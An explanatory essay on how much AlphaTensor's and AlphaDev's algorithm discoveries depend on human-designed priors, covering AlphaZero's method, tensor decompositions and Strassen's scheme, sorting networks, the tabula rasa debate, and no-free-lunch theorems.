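# Human-designed priors in AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

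## Two search problems turned into games

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are AI systems that the company DeepMind built to search for better algorithms for two basic computing tasks. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced in October 2022, looks for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. AlphaDev followed in June 2023 and looks for shorter and faster programs that sort a few numbers. In both projects, the researchers turned the search into a single-player game in which each finished game represents an algorithm and more efficient algorithms score higher. The player is a program based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

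*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) and *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) both say that their systems discovered algorithms "from scratch". The phrase is fair in that neither system began from an algorithm that people already knew. But people wrote the rules of both games, including the moves and the scoring, and designed the networks that did the learning. It is hard to judge how much the results depend on those choices without knowing the games and the method that plays them.

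### How AlphaZero learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes a state (such as the position on a chessboard), chooses an action (a move) and receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the game, and training adjusts the agent to increase its returns. No one labels individual moves as good or bad. In chess, the only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so training has to determine which of the agent's many moves led to the result.

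AlphaZero uses a neural network and a search that improve each other. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as (p, v) = f(s). It takes in a position s and outputs a policy p and a value v. The policy is a list of probabilities over the possible moves, in effect a guess at what to play. The value is a number that estimates how the game will end. One network produces both outputs, although many descriptions refer to a policy network and a value network.

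Before each move the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It plays out a large number of imagined continuations from the current position and stores them as a branching tree. At every position s already in the tree, it follows the move a that has the highest value of a formula, which in AlphaTensor's version is

Q(s,a) + c(s) · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, the sum runs over all moves b from that position, Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions to which move a has led, P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gives it, and c(s) sets the balance between Q and the rest of the formula. Q steers the search towards moves that have led to high values so far. The rest of the formula is larger for moves with high probability under the policy and few visits, so it steers the search towards those. When a continuation reaches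 a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the averages along the path. After a fixed number of continuations, the agent picks its real move according to the visit counts.

Those visit counts are usually a better guide than the policy alone, because they include some looking ahead. AlphaZero therefore uses them as a lesson for the network. If π stands for the search's distribution over moves and z for the final result of the game, training makes the quantity

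(z − v)² − π · log p

as small as possible, together with a small penalty on large network parameters. The squared term pushes the value towards the actual result, and the other pushes the policy towards what the search preferred. With a better network the next search is better too, and so are the lessons from it. Silver and colleagues started the network from random parameters, gave it the rules of the game and no human games, and let it play against itself. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training, and in a hundred-game match the fully trained version did not lose once.

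AlphaZero did so while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its network let it concentrate on a few promising lines. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing program could be both general and strong, since the same design worked for three quite different games. That made it a natural candidate for problems with far too many possibilities to enumerate. The method also does not need an opponent. In a single-player game, the agent plays alone and trains on the record of its games, which researchers still call self-play.

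### Multiplication as a tensor

Take two 2×2 matrices. Write the entries of the first as a₁, a₂ in the top row and a₃, a₄ in the bottom row, and use b and c in the same way for the second matrix and for their product. The rule that schools teach is

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄  
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃  
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

and it takes eight multiplications and four additions.

A tensor here is a three-dimensional array of numbers. A 4×4×4 tensor T can represent the multiplication of 2×2 matrices. The cell (i, j, k) holds a 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is a term in cₖ, and a 0 otherwise. For instance, the cell (2, 3, 1) holds a 1 because a₂b₃ is a term in c₁. The four formulas contain eight products, so eight of the 64 cells hold ones. T is the same whatever numbers the matrices contain.

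The simplest tensors are those of rank one. To make one, choose three lists of four numbers, u, v and w, and fill the cell (i, j, k) with uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. Now suppose that T equals the sum of R such tensors. Each entry of the product matrix is the sum of Tᵢⱼₖ aᵢ bⱼ over all i and j, and substituting the R terms for T gives

cₖ = Σᵣ wₖ⁽ʳ⁾ · (Σᵢ uᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ aᵢ) · (Σⱼ vⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ bⱼ).

*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) sets out this derivation for matrices of any size. Each rank-one term requires exactly one multiplication of a combination of a's by a combination of b's. The other operations are additions and scalings by fixed constants, which are not counted. A sum of R terms therefore gives an algorithm with R multiplications. Conversely, any algorithm that first multiplies combinations of a's by combinations of b's and then adds up the results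 gives a decomposition with one term per product. The fewest multiplications such an algorithm can use is therefore the smallest possible R, which is the rank of the tensor.

The schoolbook rule corresponds to the obvious decomposition, eight terms with a single 1 in each. It leaves no easy saving of the kind that turns xy + xz into x(y + z), because no two of the eight terms agree in more than one of their three positions. It came as a surprise, then, when the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do the job with seven multiplications in 1969. His products, in the notation above, are these:

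| Product | Combination of a's | Combination of b's | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | a₁ + a₄ | b₁ + b₄ | added to c₁ and c₄ |
| m₂ | a₃ + a₄ | b₁ | added to c₃, subtracted from c₄ |
| m₃ | a₁ | b₂ − b₄ | added to c₂ and c₄ |
| m₄ | a₄ | b₃ − b₁ | added to c₁ and c₃ |
| m₅ | a₁ + a₂ | b₄ | added to c₂, subtracted from c₁ |
| m₆ | a₃ − a₁ | b₁ + b₂ | added to c₄ |
| m₇ | a₂ − a₄ | b₃ + b₄ | added to c₁ |

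Each row is one rank-one term, with u, v and w in the last three columns. For example, the entry c₂ is m₃ + m₅, which expands to a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The unwanted product a₁b₄ cancels, as unwanted products do throughout the scheme, leaving the schoolbook formula a₁b₂ + a₂b₄.

*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) notes that six multiplications are not enough for 2×2 matrices, and that Strassen's method is essentially the only one with seven. The rank is unknown for square matrices of every size from 3×3 upwards, according to *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form* (Jacob, 2025). For 3×3, Kauers and Moosbauer gave the best known bounds at the time as 19 from below and 23 from above.

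Strassen's saving of one multiplication in eight matters mainly because the scheme also works when the entries of the 2×2 matrices are themselves matrices. Order matters when multiplying matrices, and every product in the scheme keeps the a's on the left and the b's on the right. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 multiplications where the schoolbook rule needs 64. Applying the scheme repeatedly to larger matrices makes the number of operations needed to multiply two N×N matrices grow roughly as N^2.81, where the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 7, instead of N³. Strassen's scheme needs 18 additions where the schoolbook rule needs four, but adding two large blocks takes far less computation than multiplying them.

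The same reasoning turns any scheme with R multiplications for n×n matrices into a method whose cost grows as N to the power log R / log n. A good scheme for one small size is in this way a method for all sizes, and small sizes were where AlphaTensor worked. (The lowest exponent that any method can reach for very large matrices is a separate line of research. There Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, presents a method with exponent 9/4, and an OpenAI preprint of 24 November 2026 gives 9/4 as the exact value, as Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports.)

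### TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for short decompositions into a game with few rules. The board is a tensor that starts as the tensor of the multiplication task. On each turn the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and the game subtracts the corresponding rank-one tensor from the board. Play ends when every cell is zero or when the player reaches a move limit, which the designers set so that a weak player would not go on forever. A player who reaches zero in fewer moves gets a better score.

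In their plain-language account *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) describe the board as the work that remains to be done. Once it is empty, the rank-one tensors that the player subtracted must add up to the original tensor. They therefore give a correct algorithm for every pair of matrices of that size, so nobody has to test it on examples. The number of moves is the number of multiplications. The schoolbook rule takes eight moves and Strassen's takes seven, and the order of the moves does not affect the final board.

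One move from Strassen's algorithm helps show why the game is hard. Suppose the player opens with m₃, whose lists u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1) make a tensor with four nonzero cells. Subtracting it clears one of the eight ones on the board, at (1, 2, 2), but makes three zero cells nonzero. The number of nonzero cells, the most natural measure of progress, therefore rises from eight to ten. The move is still optimal, because the game can then be finished in six more moves and no fewer. Progress depends on the rank of the remaining tensor, which the player cannot see on the board. Computing the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the tensors grow.

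AlphaZero's value estimate fills this gap. In AlphaTensor, the network takes the current tensor and predicts the returns still to come, which in this game is in effect an estimate of how many moves remain. The policy needed a bigger change. A chess position offers a few dozen moves, and AlphaZero can give each one a probability. In TensorGame for 4×4 matrices, a move consists of three lists of 16 numbers, 48 in all. The designers fixed a short list of values that each number can take. With five values, there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, more than 10³³, on every turn. AlphaTensor's network therefore samples candidate moves, and the tree search considers only those.

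The researchers trained one agent on all the formats in which no dimension exceeds five, which took about a week. It rediscovered Strassen's algorithm and the best known algorithm for 3×3 matrices, and for several formats it found algorithms with fewer multiplications than any on record. The best-known case is 4×4 matrices. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications, a record that had stood for half a century, and AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47. This scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same operation, so terms cancel more easily. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found thousands of new 4×4 schemes with 49 multiplications but none with fewer.

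In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's clearest gain was for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix. The schoolbook rule takes 100 multiplications, people had reduced that to 80, and AlphaTensor reduced it to 76. Fawzi and colleagues also used its schemes to build larger ones, improving the record for more than 70 matrix formats with dimensions up to 12. These were the records in 2022, and other methods have since lowered several of them. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025), for instance, gives a scheme that needs only rational coefficients. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 was still the record in September 2026, when Medley and colleagues used it as a benchmark.

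### Sorting, one instruction at a time

AlphaDev's problem looks more modest, since sorting three, four or five numbers is easy. But programs that sort millions of items split them into small groups and repeatedly call a small sorting routine, so removing one instruction from that routine saves an instruction at every call.

Programmers usually write in languages such as C++, and a program called a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, the elementary steps that a processor carries out. AlphaDev works directly with assembly instructions. The processor keeps the numbers it is working on in a few very fast storage slots, called registers, and has to fetch everything else from memory. A small sort consists mostly of three kinds of instruction. A move copies a number from one place to another, a compare records which of two numbers is larger, and a conditional move copies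 a number only if the last comparison had a particular result.

Conditional moves are valuable because they avoid branches, where a program jumps to different pieces of code depending on the data. A program without branches runs the same instructions in the same order whatever its input. Suppose registers P and Q hold two numbers, and the smaller should end up in P. The program copies P into a spare register and compares P with Q. Two conditional moves then take effect only if Q was smaller. The first moves Q into P, and the second moves the spare copy into Q. These four instructions put any two numbers in order.

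A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Diagrams show each number as a horizontal wire and each comparator as a vertical link between two wires. The sequence never changes in response to the data, so it translates easily into code without branches. The smallest possible networks for three, four and five numbers have three, five and nine comparators. Each comparator takes four instructions, and each number takes one instruction to load from memory and one to write back. The resulting programs have 18, 28 and 46 instructions, the same lengths as the human benchmarks that Mankowitz and colleagues set out to beat.

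### AssemblyGame

AlphaDev's game begins with an empty program, and on each turn the player appends one instruction. The player sees the current state, which consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after it has run on a fixed set of inputs. After every move, the game compares the program's output with the correct output. When the task is to sort three numbers, the test inputs cover every possible order of them. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and the player wins by producing a program that sorts correctly and is short or fast, depending on which the researchers chose to score.

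In AssemblyGame, as in TensorGame, the moves of a finished game make up the algorithm. A TensorGame player can undo any move by subtracting its negative, wasting two turns in total, but in AssemblyGame one wrong instruction can overwrite a number the program still needs and so ruin everything before it. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the game's difficulty to this as much as to the number of possible programs. Like AlphaZero, their agent combines a tree search with a network that proposes instructions and predicts returns.

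The results for routines that sort a fixed number of items were as follows.

| Numbers to sort | Comparators in the smallest network | Human benchmark (instructions) | AlphaDev (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 |

AlphaDev saved one instruction for sorting three numbers and four for sorting five, but none for sorting four. The savings were larger for routines that must sort lists of any length up to a maximum. For lengths up to four, the human benchmark has 66 instructions and AlphaDev's program has 37. The benchmark checks how many numbers there are and then calls the matching network. If there are more than two numbers, AlphaDev's program immediately sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth, if there is one, using a simplified routine that relies on the first three being in order.

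### The swap move

The instruction that AlphaDev saved on three numbers comes from a trick that Mankowitz and colleagues named the swap move. Call the numbers A, B and C. The standard network begins with a comparator on the wires of B and C, and from then on B ≤ C. Two comparators remain, one between A and C and one between the smaller of those two and B. Together they compute three outputs:

- the smallest number, min(A, B, C)
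- the middle one, max(min(A, C), B)
- the largest, max(A, C)

C is unnecessary in the first of these formulas. Since B is never larger than C, min(A, B) gives the same answer as min(A, B, C).

In the code, this makes one copy instruction unnecessary. After the comparator between A and C, a spare register holds the smaller of the two, M, while A is still in its original register, the first place. The standard program copies M over A, compares M with B, and uses two conditional moves to put the smaller in the first place and the larger in the second. AlphaDev's version leaves out the copy, so the first place still contains A during the comparison. If M is smaller than B, M must be A, because C is at least as large as B, and the right number is already in place. Otherwise, B is the smallest of the three, and the conditional move writes it over A.

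For example, if the input is 9, 2 and 7, M is 7 and the largest number is 9. Since 7 is not smaller than 2, the program writes 2 over the 9 in first place and puts 7 in the middle, which gives 2, 7, 9. The shortcut would fail without the first comparator. If B were 7 and C were 2, then M would be 2, which is smaller than 7, and the program would leave the 9 in first place. The output would be 9, 7, 9, and the 2 would be lost. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) remark in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the shorter code looks like a mistake in isolation. A programmer who translates a network one comparator at a time would not write it, because it is correct only because of what an earlier comparator has done. AlphaDev also found a related trick, the copy move, in a configuration that occurs when sorting eight numbers. There an earlier step guarantees that D ≥ min(A, C), so min(A,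 C) can replace min(A, C, D).

The researchers translated the routines for three, four and five numbers back into C++, and the maintainers of libc++, the LLVM project's C++ standard library, accepted them as the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. For five numbers the team used a version with 43 instructions instead of 42 because it produced more efficient C++. Mankowitz and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 70 per cent on sequences of five numbers and about 1.7 per cent on sequences of more than 250,000. They attribute the gain to the branchless code as well as to the swap move; removing one instruction would not by itself make a routine 70 per cent faster. Their patch was titled "Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5". Branchless code based on sorting networks existed before AlphaDev, and the human benchmarks of 18, 28 and 46 instructions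 are examples of it.

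## What learning from a blank slate means

*Tabula rasa* is Latin for a blank slate. In philosophy, the phrase refers to the view, usually associated with John Locke, that a mind starts empty and gets all its contents from experience. In research on game-playing programs, it has a narrower meaning, which comes from two DeepMind papers about AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained only on games against itself. Its network began with random parameters, so its first games consisted of random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes this as learning "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules". *A general reinforcement learning algorithm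 that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) explains "tabula rasa" as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data".

Tabula rasa learning in this sense starts from random behaviour, with no human examples and no knowledge of the task beyond its rules. Only domain-specific knowledge counts against the claim, so general methods are allowed, such as a tree search that works for many different board games or the procedure that trains the network. Silver and colleagues point out that the same algorithm learned three different games, as evidence that they had built in nothing domain-specific. This is good evidence against hidden knowledge of Go, but weaker evidence against knowledge of what the three games have in common, since in all of them two players take turns on a grid, see the whole position and know exactly where each move leads. Skill in one game also did not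 carry over to another, and *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues tested whether human examples were useful by training a second network with the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It chose the expert's move in about 60 per cent of test positions and predicted human moves better than the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, and after three days it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The experiment showed that a Go program could do without human games, but it did not measure the contribution of anything else that people had supplied.

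### The knowledge AlphaGo Zero had

Silver and colleagues listed the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero. They defined domain knowledge as anything someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different two-player game. The list has four items, and AlphaZero kept most of them.

| Item | What AlphaGo Zero had | What AlphaZero did |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The legal moves in each position, the position that each move leads to, and the end of the game (when both players pass, or after 722 moves) | Kept them, for each game |
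| Scoring | Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result even if play stops before the players have settled their borders | Kept it for Go |
| Shape of the board | A 19×19 image as input, to match a network designed for images | Kept a grid, sized for each game |
| Symmetries | Rotated and reflected positions are equivalent, and so are positions with the colours swapped, apart from the points White gets for moving second | Dropped rotations and reflections, but still showed the board from the side of the player to move |

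AlphaGo Zero had none of the advice about good play that earlier programs relied on. In Go, an eye is an empty point surrounded by a player's own stones, and a group of stones usually needs its eyes to survive. All previous programs had a rule against filling one's own eyes. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule, so it had to learn to avoid this mistake.

Of the items on the list, the symmetries most resemble help. A Go position has eight equivalent versions, counting rotations and reflections. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, which gave it eight times as much data from the same games. During its search, it also randomly rotated or reflected each position before evaluating it, so that errors specific to one orientation tended to average out. AlphaZero did neither, even when it played Go, because the same algorithm had to work for chess, where pawns move only forward and castling differs on the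 two sides. It also used nearly the same settings for every game, whereas the team had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically for Go.

AlphaZero nevertheless won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues conclude that a general approach can recover the performance of one that exploits symmetries. But the two programs also differed in other ways. For example, both trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero processed 4,096 positions per step and AlphaGo Zero 2,048. The result therefore shows that a program could reach this level without exploiting symmetries, but not how much training the symmetries had saved.

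AlphaZero's list of domain knowledge was no shorter. In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues give five items, including the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration, and a maximum length for chess and shogi games, based on how long games typically last. These two are minor facts about how people and programs usually play, and they can't be learned from the rules alone. The team also tested one of its larger choices, the arrangement of chess and shogi moves on a grid that matches the board. Replacing the grid with a plain list of moves made training slightly slower, and the final result was almost identical.

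### Marcus's objection

A psychologist at New York University, Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that none of these programs was a blank slate. He describes the abilities of any person, animal or machine with the formula

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and reduce a to something minimal, such as a rule for adjusting the network after a reward. AlphaGo Zero had much more than that. Programmers wrote its tree search, which it could not have learned from its games. They gave it the rules and the form of the board. They chose a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every point of the board, so that a pattern learned in one place is available everywhere. They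 also added the eight symmetries. Most of the people involved knew Go well, and one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. Marcus concludes that the program shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

Marcus supports this by comparing AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. That program had no built-in rules, game-specific representation, symmetries or tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate. Marcus thinks it is unlikely that it could have mastered Go, and infers that the added structure accounts for part of AlphaGo Zero's strength. He had no experimental evidence for this, and he calls this positive half of his argument the weaker half.

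Measurements in the AlphaGo Zero paper give Marcus better support. They use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues rated the finished program at 5,185. Without search, when the same trained network just played the move to which it gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo. In another experiment, they trained four network designs on one fixed set of games. Replacing the older kind of convolutional network with a newer kind, the residual network, added more than 600 points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. In Marcus's terms, these gains came from people changing r while e stayed the same.

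However, some items on Marcus's list are more specific to Go than others. AlphaZero didn't use the rotations and reflections and still won. The convolutional network suits Go because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, since a pawn's legal moves depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish at chess with the same kind of network, so the network didn't need to match the game closely. The objection is strongest for tree search, the most general item on the list, because every version used it and was much weaker without it.

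Part of the disagreement is about what "tabula rasa" means. Marcus takes the term literally, and titles such as *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* encourage that reading. The 2018 definition excludes only domain-specific knowledge, so a program can satisfy it and still contain all the general machinery that Marcus lists. The remaining dispute is over how well success in these games predicts success elsewhere. Marcus expected the same machinery to work for other two-player games with exact rules and no hidden information, and to become less effective as problems became less like such games.

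### Why no learner starts from nothing

No learning program is literally a blank slate. Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner must have some bias, meaning any basis for preferring one generalisation to another besides consistency with the examples. Without a bias, a program can recall the examples it has seen but has no basis for classifying new ones.

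*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a learner predicting whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the learner has tasted six of them. Four ways of labelling the remaining two fit everything it has tasted, and for each untasted kind, two of the four predict "tasty" and two predict "not tasty". Tasting the same six kinds again will not help. The learner needs a further assumption, for instance that smell matters more than colour.

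The no-free-lunch theorems extend this point to whole classes of methods. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. A problem here is a function f that gives every candidate solution a score. A search algorithm a tries candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and may use the scores it has seen to decide what to try next. Let d be the list of scores after m tries. The theorem states that the sum

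Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all possible functions f,

is the same for every algorithm a. Averaged over all possible problems, then, no search algorithm does better than choosing at random.

For example, suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. Whatever order an algorithm tries the candidates in, it finds its first 1 on the first try in four problems, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining problem has no 1. No rule for choosing the next candidate can change these counts, because across all eight problems the scores already seen don't help predict the rest.

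Search works in practice because the problems that people care about are a small and unusual selection. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance as

Σ P(f) · D(f), again taken over all f,

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on it. The sum is large when the algorithm does well on the problems it is likely to meet, or in Wolpert and Macready's word, when the two are "aligned". Built-in knowledge is one way to align them. A designer who knows that two positions are equivalent can make the program treat them alike, which helps on every problem where this is true and hurts on others.

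The theorems are easy to overuse. They average over all functions with equal weight, and nearly all of those functions are patternless lists of scores. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they reject the popular conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally good. They accept Mitchell's lesson that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must contain a bias. Wolpert also says that the equal weighting is a tool for proofs, not a description of the world. He mentions exceptions, including some problems in co-evolution, a field close to search in which candidates compete with one another. TensorGame and AssemblyGame have no opponent, so the ordinary theorem for search is the relevant one, insofar as the player treats the score as a black box.

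The theorems also don't show that the bias has to be specific to the task. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) highlights results in which a general preference for simple explanations is enough for learning if the data are simple. Wolpert replies that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which problems will turn up. Both can be right, since every learner needs a bias and one broad bias may work for many tasks.

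Marcus also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that *a* can never be zero. But the theorem does not determine how far above zero *a* has to be, and it applies to the Atari program as much as to AlphaGo Zero. Since all learning systems have something built in, the useful question is which knowledge a system's designers built in and how much of the result depends on it.

### Three kinds of built-in knowledge

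From here on, "prior" means anything the designers fixed before learning began that makes some solutions easier to find than others. A prior can contain three kinds of knowledge.

- **Task knowledge** is the rules, the legal moves and the test for success.
- **Structural knowledge** is facts about the problem that help the search without giving an answer, such as symmetries.
- **Solution knowledge** is known algorithms, human examples or partial answers.

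Two tests are enough to classify most of the knowledge that designers build into a system. An item is task knowledge if the problem would be undefined without it. It is solution knowledge if the designers could have supplied it only because somebody had already solved the problem, at least in part. Anything else they knew about the problem is structural. By these tests, AlphaGo Zero's rules and scoring are task knowledge, and the grid and the symmetries are structural. The human games that AlphaGo learned from were solution knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero used none. Tree search only just counts as structural. AlphaGo Zero's version relies on the player being able to work out exactly where each move leads, which is possible in Go, chess and many other games, but not in games with dice or hidden cards.

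AlphaTensor's reward is a harder case. The agent loses one point per move, and it loses further points if it has not reduced the tensor to zero by the move limit. Fawzi and colleagues set this penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor. If one failed game ends with a tensor known to need at most two more moves, and another with a tensor known to need at most twenty, the first scores 18 points higher. Without the penalty they would score the same, and the agent could not learn which failure was closer to success. The penalty is a hint, since the game would be well defined without it. But the hint is structural, because mathematicians can bound a tensor's rank without knowing a fast way to multiply matrices, whereas a reward for using products that resemble Strassen's would be solution knowledge.

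AlphaDev's reward compares the program's output with the correct output, so the designers had to know what each test list looks like once it is sorted. They did not have to know a short program that sorts it. The correct output is task knowledge because it is part of what sorting means, even though using it in the reward looks more like giving away the answer.

Examples generated by formula are hard to classify for a different reason. Like human examples, they are solved problems. Fawzi and colleagues made these synthetic demonstrations by choosing rank-one tensors at random and adding them up, and they trained the network to recover the pieces from the sum. The demonstrations are not solution knowledge, because none was a solution to matrix multiplication and the designers could have produced any number of them without Strassen's algorithm. They are structural, because they rely on the fact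 that a tensor is easy to build from its pieces but hard to take apart. They would count as solution knowledge if the designers had chosen the random pieces to look like those in known algorithms.

When a list of moves leaves out bad ones, classifying the list requires knowing why they are missing. Leaving out a move because the rules forbid it uses task knowledge. Leaving out a move because someone has proved that it can never help uses structural knowledge. Leaving out a move because good players or good algorithms do not use it builds a trace of their solutions into the list. The old rule against filling one's own eyes in Go was at least partly of this last kind. AlphaTensor's short list of permitted numbers, F (for instance −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2), is less clear-cut. Fawzi and colleagues explain that whole numbers avoid rounding errors and so keep the algorithms exact. That explains why F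 is a finite list but not why it should stop at 2. Strassen's algorithm also uses numbers this small, so a designer who knew it would have had another reason to expect the list to be enough.

Omitted moves also differ from the other hard cases because training cannot undo their effect. A network can unlearn a poor initial preference, and later games can outweigh a misleading example, but the agent can never play a move that is not on the list.

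### What "from scratch" claims

The claim that a system learned from a blank slate can be read in three ways. The literal reading requires that nobody built anything in, a standard no learner could meet. DeepMind's 2018 definition allows rules and general methods but no other knowledge of the domain. The loosest reading requires only that the designers supplied no knowledge of solutions.

AlphaZero nearly meets the 2018 definition, with small exceptions such as the typical length of a game. AlphaGo Zero, the program for which DeepMind first made the claim, meets it only if the symmetries of the board count as part of the rules. Following from the rules isn't enough to make the symmetries part of them, because everything else that is true of Go also follows from the rules, including the best move in every position.

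Fawzi and colleagues use "tabula rasa" for AlphaZero's results in board games, and write that their own system "discovers from scratch many provably correct matrix multiplication algorithms". Their accompanying blog post says that it started "without any knowledge about existing matrix multiplication algorithms". The post also credits "a novel neural network architecture that incorporates problem-specific inductive biases", along with the synthetic data and a way of exploiting symmetries. An inductive bias is a bias in Mitchell's sense, so people had fitted the system to the problem. This is compatible with its knowing no existing algorithms, because the biases are structural knowledge and the algorithms are solution knowledge. AlphaTensor therefore learned "from scratch" on the loosest reading, but not on the 2018 definition, which rules out problem-specific help. The paper reports that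 the added components made the system perform much better than a plain AlphaZero agent.

Mankowitz and colleagues use "from scratch" in several ways. When they write that AlphaDev "builds an assembly program from scratch", they mean that each game begins with an empty program. They also trained the agent from scratch, meaning that its network had learned nothing beforehand. Their wording is strongest when they compare AlphaDev with AlphaDev-S, a variant that searches for programs by making random changes instead of using reinforcement learning. They report that AlphaDev did consistently better "when learning from scratch without previous knowledge".

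In context, "without previous knowledge" means that AlphaDev's search begins with an empty program rather than one that already works. That claim is true, but like AlphaTensor's, it concerns only knowledge of solutions. AlphaDev was not a literal blank slate, although the phrase by itself suggests one. Its designers selected a subset of the processor's instructions for it to use. They also gave its network one part for reading assembly code and another for reading the contents of registers and memory, because they considered it critical that the agent could represent the structure of programs.

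## The moves the designers allowed

Every number in a TensorGame move must come from the factor set F, a short list of values that the designers fixed in advance. Fawzi and colleagues used {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} for ordinary arithmetic and {0, 1} for arithmetic modulo 2. They also limited every game to 125 moves.

The move limit excludes very little. The schoolbook rule fits within it for every format in the main experiments, including the largest, 5×5 matrices, where the rule takes 125 multiplications. In other settings, a limit can reveal more about the answer. In a side experiment, the team looked for the border rank of three tensors, which is the smallest number of rank-one tensors whose sum can approximate a tensor arbitrarily closely. Mathematicians already knew the answers were 2, 5 and 10, and the team set the limit at 12.

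### How many moves there are

For n×n matrices, a move consists of 3n² numbers, each with |F| possible values, where |F| is the size of the factor set.

| Matrices | Numbers in a move | Moves with F = {−2, …, 2} | Moves with F = {0, 1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 12 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 4,096 |
| 3×3 | 27 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 4×4 | 48 | 3.6 × 10³³ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5×5 | 75 | 2.6 × 10⁵² | 3.8 × 10²² |

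AlphaTensor's network generates each move piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, because no network can have a separate output for each of 10³³ moves, or even for each of 10¹⁴. It generates 32 samples at each new position, and the tree search considers only the sampled moves. In the search formula, a move's share of the 32 samples replaces P(s,a), so a move sampled four times gets 1/8.

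Sampling leaves out nearly every legal move at any one position, but if a move leads to good results, training makes the network more likely to propose it and others like it. Training can't do this for a move that contains a 3, because the network has no way to assign it any probability.

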